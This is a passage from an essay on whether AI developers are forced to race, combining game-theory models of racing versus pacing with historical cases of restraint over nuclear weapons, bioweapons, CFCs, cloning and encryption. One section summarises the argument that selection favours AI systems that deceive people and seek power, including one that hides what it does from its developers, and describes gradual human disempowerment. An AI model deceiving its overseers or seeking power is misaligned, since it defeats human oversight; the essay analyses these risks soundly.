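Dafoe thought determinists and constructivists could both be right, at different scales. Cyclists' tastes could determine which tyre became standard, while competition between whole economies ensured that people would have cheap transport of some kind. The length of time considered matters too. Suppose fifty of a hundred kingdoms refuse a new weapon, and in each generation their neighbours conquer a fifth of those still refusing or frighten them into adopting it. Forty kingdoms still refuse after one generation, but only about five after ten. The result would look almost inevitable to someone looking back over three centuries, but a king would still have had a real choice about whether to adopt the weapon.

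European history gives the theory some support. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. But the usual explanations of which ones survived may give technology too much credit. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can adopt determinism without noticing, and that soldiers and political leaders often believe technology transforms war. Leaders who believe this will buy the technology whether or not it wins battles, so its presence in every army doesn't prove that it was decisive.

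### Why both developers race

Suppose two AI companies each choose between racing and pacing (deliberately limiting how fast they advance their AI's capabilities). If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and cut corners without either gaining a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
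|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gets 1 more by racing than by not racing, so racing is a dominant strategy. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Either company could still pace. Competition takes the choice away only in the sense that a shopkeeper "has no choice" but to match a competitor's prices. She can refuse, but she will lose money. The example doesn't support the no-difference claim, since each company's decision makes a large difference to the other. It doesn't support the no-joint-control claim either, since the two could do much better by acting together.

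Now suppose a government fines any company that races, and the fine reduces its payoff by 2. Racing then gives 2 if the rival paces and −1 if the rival races, while pacing still gives 3 and 0, so pacing is better whatever the rival does. If both companies pace, the government never collects the fine, and each company gets 3 instead of the 1 it got when both raced. But the government has to catch violations reliably. If it catches only half of them, the expected fine is 1, which cancels the gain from racing.

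Companies that compete repeatedly may not need a government to keep them from racing. Suppose each company paces until the other races, then races in every later round. If there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts two rounds on average. A company that keeps pacing expects a payoff of 3 a round, or 6 in total. A company that races at once gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5. If the chance of another round falls to 25%, the expected total is 4 for pacing and 4.33 for racing. So the threat of retaliation fails if companies think the next breakthrough will settle the contest.

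A stag hunt is an easier problem. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a lone racer gets 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A company that expects its rival to pace now does better by pacing (3 rather than 2), and one that expects its rival to race does better by racing (1 rather than 0). Neither wants to break an agreement the other is keeping, so they need assurance about each other's conduct more than fines.

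### What a shared catastrophe changes

The risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the first game now carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with −6, whether one company races or both. A lone racer then has an 80% chance of getting 4 and a 20% chance of getting −6, which averages 2. The other payoffs change as follows.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
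|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 | −1.2 |
| Company races | 2 | −0.4 |

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates where this change happens. The threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be relative to how good winning would be, each compared with a world in which nobody builds the system. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 50%. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1%. In the two-company game, winning alone is worth 1 more than mutual pacing and a disaster is worth 9 less, so the threshold is 10%.

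One commenter objected that people in power may not value the outcomes this way. An ageing leader might think a powerful AI could save him from dying, so that for him the gain from winning would be nearly as large as the loss from a disaster. The companies may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will race no matter what assurances it receives.

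In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a greater catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. His reasoning applies when the rival is already racing. In the table above, a company facing such a rival gains 0.8 by racing too. It would gain the same amount if the loss from the disaster were 6,000 instead of 6, because it would suffer the disaster either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He concludes that companies or states may deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good, and that smaller disasters along the way won't stop them.

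Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach the opposite result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from an uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says the results differ because they model the decision before a race begins, while he models it once the race is under way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding shared risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

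Tan is right that stopping alone may achieve nothing, but a race that has begun can still end. Two companies racing each other expect −0.4 each, and both would expect 3 if they stopped together. His result also requires the risk to stay the same when one company drops out. If the remaining company, without a competitor, could reduce the risk from 20% to 5%, the one that dropped out would expect −0.3, which is better than −0.4. But the remaining company would then expect 3.5, so each would want the other to stop.

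States differ in strength as well as in what they fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, the states may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. Or the leader may want to pause while the weaker state sees its only chance to overtake. Trust can't solve the problem in this last case, because the weaker state prefers to race even when it is sure that the leader will pause.

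Roussel and colleagues also find that states have more reason to pause when losing the race would harm them less, and when they are unsure who could win it. They think a pause is becoming more plausible as experts and the public grow more worried. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and opinion polls are indirect evidence of what governments believe. The general point is still sound, because states act on the risks they perceive.

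### How much safety a racing team gives up

Companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

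A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. With n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so its expected loss from the added risk is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With five teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

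How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity lets it choose 0.6, because the runner-up is then less willing to risk disaster to overtake it. With μ = 2, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

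| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity increases the risk here, and more teams usually do too. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

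The model assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter objected that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work well in the real world. Another suggested adding a government regulator. If teams could sell only systems that passed a safety test, a team would gain nothing by finishing early with one that failed.

### Races in which rivals can respond

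In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

In one example, safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and a firm's profits respond twice as strongly to its own progress as to its rival's. If the risk from racing is below 0.5 on the model's scale, permanent pacing is unstable because either firm would gain by breaking away. Above 1, constant racing is unstable because a leader gains by slowing down briefly, even if its rival never will. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last, and both firms prefer pacing. If safety research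 advances at 90% of a racing firm's speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing can last at much lower risk.

Two firms stuck in the worse pattern may find it hard to get out, even when they would lose little by trying. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, even if the rival keeps racing. But that is still a loss, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing won't slow down.

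Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new systems until they deploy them, a firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before its rival notices. Teams in the earlier model were safest when they knew nothing because they could use information only to judge how many precautions to skip, whereas firms in this model can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its word.

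*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the move from an AI that automates the work of machine-learning engineers to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the main scenario, three racing companies make this move in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller.

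Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than predicting them, and then sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose the speed the scenario requires. The limit would also be very strict. Because he assumes that compute doubles every six months, cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22. By his formula, stretching it to 69 months means spending about 0.06% of compute on capability research, which is close to a halt.

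His comparison of causes is more useful. Companies in the model race partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates, and partly because each wants the prize for coming first. The prize matters a great deal, even with only three companies competing for it. If he removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the extra risk from racing disappears. If he averages over both orders of removing the two causes, the figure is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario is 25% instead of 75%.

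People may not respond to incentives as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, and the race lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

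The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers also found that the 338 players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. They hadn't planned these tests in advance, so the results need repeating. The risk in the experiment was also private, whereas a catastrophe would affect everyone. Still, the results suggest that one side's restraint can spread as well as its recklessness, since players facing a safe opponent were more likely to switch to safe development.

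*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopted more extreme policies than people did when tested on the same game. Companies that ask such models for strategic advice might therefore get worse guidance than they would from a group of volunteers.

### From races to whole societies

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning broadly in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others then disconnect theirs, and soon they all earn nothing again.

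Alexander thought that competition would destroy anything people value if sacrificing it gave someone an advantage. He listed several things that hold this process back, including spare resources and coordination, but expected technology to weaken them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2019, in "Moloch Hasn't Won", that Alexander had treated perfect competition as normal when it is rare. People still have art, friendships and weekends, which they could hardly keep if competition were always so intense that a single concession would ruin any farmer, employer or government.

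The number of competitors also matters more than Alexander's example suggests. If three large farms caused the same total damage, each farm's waste would cost its owner $333 a month, and he would install a $300 filter without anyone making him. With four farms, his waste would cost him only $250, less than the filter, so he might not install one. Having few AI companies is less reassuring than having few farms, because AI companies expect a prize for being first, while fish farmers gain nothing from polluting before the others do.

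In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI systems themselves. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that do well. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to give more power to systems that need less supervision, because supervision is slow. He thinks systems that deceive people and seek power will spread at the expense of those that don't.

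The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that this process looks more like domestication. Dogs evolved too, but breeders selected them for obedience, and companies can choose docile AI systems in the same way. They agree with Hendrycks that systems copying themselves without human supervision could be very dangerous. The comparison with dogs is persuasive as long as people can see the traits they are selecting. A breeder can tell when a dog bites, but a company that keeps whichever system appears most honest may be keeping the one best at hiding what it does.

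*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and states respond to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, a government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to voters. Each replacement may make sense to the organisation making it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no single defining event. Without such an event, it is hard to say when anyone should have objected.

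*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism matters because their opponents hope for an interruption. If voters who are losing their jobs elect a government that limits automation, the process may stall well before they lose influence. But if people notice only after governments have stopped depending on them, it will be too late to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and a carefully moderated growth in AI's influence, so they clearly don't believe the outcome is beyond joint control.

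### How hard does competition press on AI developers?

Competition removes the most choice when there are many competitors, each can barely cover its costs, and those that lose disappear. A bakery in a town with fifty others may have to close if it spends 5% more than they do. Its owner may have principled reasons for spending more, but in a few years the town's bakeries will belong to people who kept their costs down.

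Frontier AI is a long way from this. Only a handful of companies compete, so they can watch and negotiate with one another. They can also make costly choices as long as their investors will cover losses and their customers will wait a few months for a better product. Companies that fell behind have usually survived. Google trailed OpenAI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but three years later its models were again among the strongest. Governments can also use taxes, contracts, liability law and licences to change what companies gain by racing.

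States have no government above them, but they too are now less likely to be eliminated than Dafoe's theory requires. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest destroyed states quite often before 1945 but has rarely done so since. A country that adopts a technology ten years late may become poorer or less influential, but it will probably survive and can still catch up.

The pressure may act on people instead, and faster than it does on companies. A board can replace a cautious chief executive in an afternoon, and ambitious researchers can leave a slow company for a fast one. If directors and investors consistently favour people who want to race, companies will behave as though they had no choice, even when they could easily survive slowing down. If a single breakthrough could give one company or country permanent dominance, its rivals could not recover from losing once, and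 the mildness of past competition would be a poor guide to the pressure they face.

Experts disagree about which of these views is right. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one participant expected AI companies to behave as car and chemical makers had, but worse, because the winner might take everything. Another thought that a little coordination would ease competition considerably, and suggested that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company to police one another. Both could be right, since companies under strong pressure to race may still be able to reach agreements.

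### Beliefs that create the pressure they describe

In the game with a 20% risk of disaster, a company should pace if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will do the same. Two companies that each put the chance at 40% will both race. With the same technology, they would both pace if each put it at 50%. In either case, each company will conclude that it judged its rival correctly.

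After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies warned that it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built more of its own, and by about 1970 it had overtaken the United States. The mistaken estimate wasn't the only reason for the American build-up, since the air force and missile makers wanted one anyway. But it made the build-up look like a response to a race that the Soviet Union had hardly entered.

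Beliefs about technology can also come from everyday experience. Dotson (2015) examines how the constraints people live under affect what they think they can decide, drawing on work about how people come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. Someone who can't park her car without a smartphone may well conclude that smartphones were bound to take over, even though the car park's owner could have kept the coin machine.

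The computer-chip industry turned a prediction into a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. From the early 1990s, American chip makers published joint roadmaps, which later became international, setting out what the industry would need to keep up this rate. A company that made lenses or chemicals could then invest years ahead, confident that its customers would be ready for its products. Chip makers also assumed that their rivals would meet the published dates, so they tried to beat those dates, and in the late 1990s the interval between generations of chips shrank from three years to about two. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that such trends persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will.

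The roadmaps show that fierce competitors can agree on the timing of a technology, but this agreement was unusually easy to keep. A lens maker gained nothing by being ready two years before anyone could use its lenses, so meeting the schedule suited nearly everyone. An AI company that agreed to a slower schedule might gain a great deal by breaking it, unless it feared a disaster enough to prefer the slower pace or expected a penalty that would wipe out the gain.

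## Have societies held back technologies that promised an advantage?

Chip makers kept to their roadmaps because nearly all of them gained from it. Holding a technology back is harder, because it means giving up an advantage that a rival may then take. If people had never managed this together, the claim that they can't jointly control technology would look generally true. One clear success would show that the claim doesn't hold for every technology, though it could still hold for AI.

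Barnett and colleagues, who are sceptical that societies can hold back useful technologies, expect restraint to fail only when a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can supply. They therefore make exceptions for nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would come slowly. They base their argument on nuclear weapons, printing, machinery exports and encryption. Historical cases could contradict this argument, which makes it much better than a flat claim that nothing can be stopped.

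Successful restraint can stop, delay or redirect a technology. Stopping it means that nobody builds or uses it while the restraint lasts. Delaying it means that it arrives later than it otherwise would have, and redirecting it means that people end up with a different version or use it for something else. The sceptic mainly denies that people can stop a valuable technology, but someone worried about AI might be satisfied with a long delay or a safer design.

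### Most countries that considered the bomb don't have one

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) describes many similar forecasts. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy in February 1963 that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. A month later Kennedy told reporters there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought the number might reach 32 by 1995.

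Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had the bomb ten years later. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six warheads, according to the history site Bunk, and dismantled them around 1990. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

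Forecasters rarely overlooked a country that later got the bomb. Their usual mistake was to list countries that could have built one and didn't, partly, Yusuf thinks, because they paid more attention to what governments could do than to what those governments wanted. Healey's claim was already doubtful when he made it, because Beaton and a colleague estimated two years later that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

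*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one (16 in another summary of the same paper) and 10 that acquired weapons. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb did not acquire it, and most of these held back before launching a programme. Most of the countries that did launch one succeeded.

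Sceptics can reply that many of these countries had a substitute for the bomb, which is largely true. West Germany and Japan didn't need their own while the United States promised to defend them with its nuclear weapons. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) counts such promises among the main barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons, along with treaties and sanctions. But governments created these alliances, and sometimes threatened to weaken them if an ally pursued the bomb, whereas coal existed long before anyone needed a substitute for nuclear power. If people can create a substitute deliberately, the lack of one today doesn't show that restraint is impossible. Sweden is also hard for sceptics to explain, because it belonged to no alliance and still gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, after years of argument about cost and morality, though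 some Swedish officers probably expected American help in a war.

The forecasts may even have helped to prevent what they predicted. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes other countries more likely to detect secret weapons work and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. Both effects exist largely because officials who feared that reactors would lead to bombs put controls on the reactors. Alarm over the missile gap, by contrast, helped to start an arms race.

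This is a real but limited success. Nobody stopped the technology, and the countries that had it first have kept it. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 nuclear warheads existed in January 2026. The restraint also needs constant upkeep. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Brewer and colleagues had warned six years earlier that allies were losing confidence in American protection.

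### Two treaties, one with a way to catch cheats

By the 1960s, American field trials suggested that aircraft spraying germs could infect people over very large areas. President Nixon ended the offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 anyway. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

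The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

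A government that has a good substitute for a weapon won't necessarily give the weapon up. The United States and the Soviet Union both had thousands of nuclear warheads, but Nixon gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them. So Nixon's decision can't be explained just by saying that he didn't need them. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which nobody could disprove without inspections.

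Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to cut production, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. CFC production has fallen by about 99%.

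In 1987, substitutes were available for spray cans but weren't ready for many other uses, so their availability doesn't fully explain this success, though people often say it does. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would have paid more for a replacement. The treaty gave companies a reason to resume the search by guaranteeing them customers. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch.

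Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The treaty mostly led manufacturers to switch chemicals rather than stop making products such as refrigerators. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

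The CFC case shows that people can agree to give up a technology before it has good substitutes. But no country expected CFCs to help it dominate its neighbours, so the case doesn't refute the sceptic about technologies that promise such power, which are the hardest to give up.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong gene might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the suspension with rules. Researchers could resume most of the work if they matched their precautions to the danger. For the riskier experiments they would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak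 to survive outside them.

The American government turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and began to loosen them a few years later, when the feared harms hadn't appeared. The technique promised a great deal, and laboratories competed to use it. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA that officials hadn't yet approved, and had to repeat the work. A year later scientists working with the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin. Berg and his colleagues had delayed the field by perhaps a year or two and made its methods safer, which was roughly what Berg had asked for.

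Human cloning has been on hold for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell, in 1997, and many countries banned the cloning of people soon afterwards. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning has been technically feasible for only about one human generation, but it may have been feasible for less time than that. Scientists in Shanghai first reported cloning monkeys by Dolly's method in 2018, and their successful experiment took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two living babies. For the first twenty years, then, we can't easily tell whether people chose not to clone humans or found it too difficult. The advantage was also small, because infertile couples had other treatments, and scientists who had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells learned after 2006 to make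 similar cells from ordinary skin.

Restraint over heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that can pass to later generations, has a worse record. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in pregnancies until scientists understood the risks better and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. One scientist had been able to break the rule, and other countries learned of it because he publicised it. The rule survived, however. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no rush of imitators followed.

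### An aircraft that one government declined to build

Supersonic airliners are a useful test of whether a country must match a rival's progress. By 1971 Britain and France were flying prototypes of Concorde, and the Soviet Union was flying the Tu-144. American officials had predicted that airlines would buy about 500 supersonic aircraft. Congress nevertheless stopped funding Boeing's version that year, after a campaign over its cost, its noise and its possible effect on the atmosphere. In 1973 the United States also banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land, which closed many potential routes to Concorde.

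The United States lost very little by holding back. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. They crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time but used far more fuel per passenger than a Boeing 747. The technology turned out not to be worth much, so the case is weak evidence that people can give up a valuable one. But legislators in 1971 didn't know that, and many people warned them that America would lose its lead in aviation. Governments have to judge an advantage before they have seen it, so they can believe they have to race when they don't.

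The ban also made supersonic flight less valuable than it would otherwise have been, and restraint may have done the same to nuclear power, the sceptic's other example. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports that each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity used to cut building costs by a constant fraction. From about 1970, public opposition and new regulations slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. If nuclear power lost to coal and gas partly because people restrained it, we can't fully explain the restraint by saying that coal and gas were nearly as cheap.

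### Bans that leaked

The sceptic's other examples did fail. Parliament had already outlawed recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1750 it banned the export of tools for making one textile after another. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened the first mill of that type in England. Smugglers took out parts and drawings, and officials enforced the laws poorly. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the last ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

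In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally sell software abroad only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers. Searching the same share of 128-bit keys would have taken those machines about 10²³ years. Anyone who wanted keys that long could still get them, because Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991 and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode calls, but hardly anyone bought it. The government dropped most of the export rules in 2000.

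The rules still delayed the spread of strong encryption, and foreign customers spent years using weaker software than Americans had. The government also left some weak encryption in place without meaning to. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old short keys, because nobody had removed them.

These cases are weaker evidence against joint control than sceptics suppose. Britain wanted to keep using industrial machinery while denying it to others, and the United States wanted the same for encryption. The Catholic rulers who licensed printers likewise wanted presses for their own decrees and prayer books. These failures show that useful knowledge tends to leak when someone tries to monopolise it, but we can't infer from them what would have happened if everyone able to build the technology had agreed not to.

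| Technology | Expected advantage | Substitutes | Who had to hold back | Could others detect breaches? | How long restraint lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Protection by an ally, for some | Dozens of governments | Often | Treaty in force since 1970 | Limited to nine states, not stopped |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, possibly large | Nuclear weapons, for a few | All governments | Rarely | Treaty since 1972 | Stopped in the US, continued in secret in the USSR |
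| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment, other stem cells | Any well-equipped laboratory | Rarely | Since 1997 | No known case, perhaps only delayed |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Embryo screening | Any well-equipped laboratory | Rarely | Broken in 2018, then resumed | Delayed |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | Few | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Partly, by funders | Seven months, then rules | Briefly delayed, made safer |
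| Supersonic airliners | Seemed large, proved small | Ordinary jets | Three groups of builders | Easily | In the US, since 1971 | Stopped in the US, built elsewhere until uneconomic |
| CFCs | Moderate | Many came after the treaty | Every country, but few large producers | Yes, from the air | Since 1987 | Redirected to other chemicals |
| British machinery | Large | Few | Britain alone | Poorly | 1750 to 1843 | Delayed at most |
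| Strong encryption | Large | Free and foreign software | The US alone | Hardly at all | Until 2000 | Delayed |

The no-joint-control claim is false of technology in general. Governments acting together nearly ended CFC production and kept the number of nuclear states far below what informed people expected. But the table contains no case in which people permanently stopped a technology that was clearly going to give its owners a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage, so the sceptic's claim may still hold for technologies of that kind. Few technologies fit that description, though, so this narrower claim has had very few tests. In the clearest one, nuclear weapons, restraint achieved a good deal.

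### What two larger collections add

Eight or nine famous cases are a small sample, and two research projects have tried to assemble more. Maas, the AI governance scholar, has listed about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. He includes any technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever their reasons.

Technologies that promised an advantage have gone unused for very different reasons. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says that weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and that English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States,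 Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

The missing shuttle is evidence about whether technologies arrive as soon as they are possible, but not about control, since nobody decided to do without it. Some of Maas's other explanations are open to dispute. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries would explain much of it. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but they left many guns in the countryside, though they controlled gunmaking tightly. They had also already won the civil wars and faced little threat from abroad. Maas himself says that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure clearly mattered in only a few cases. So his list has far fewer than 160 examples of people deliberately giving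 up an advantage.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test: someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them, such as risks to strangers. The researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then investigate the promising ones. This method can show that restraint happens and how it works, but not how often it happens. By October 2023 they had investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others they hadn't investigated, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans.

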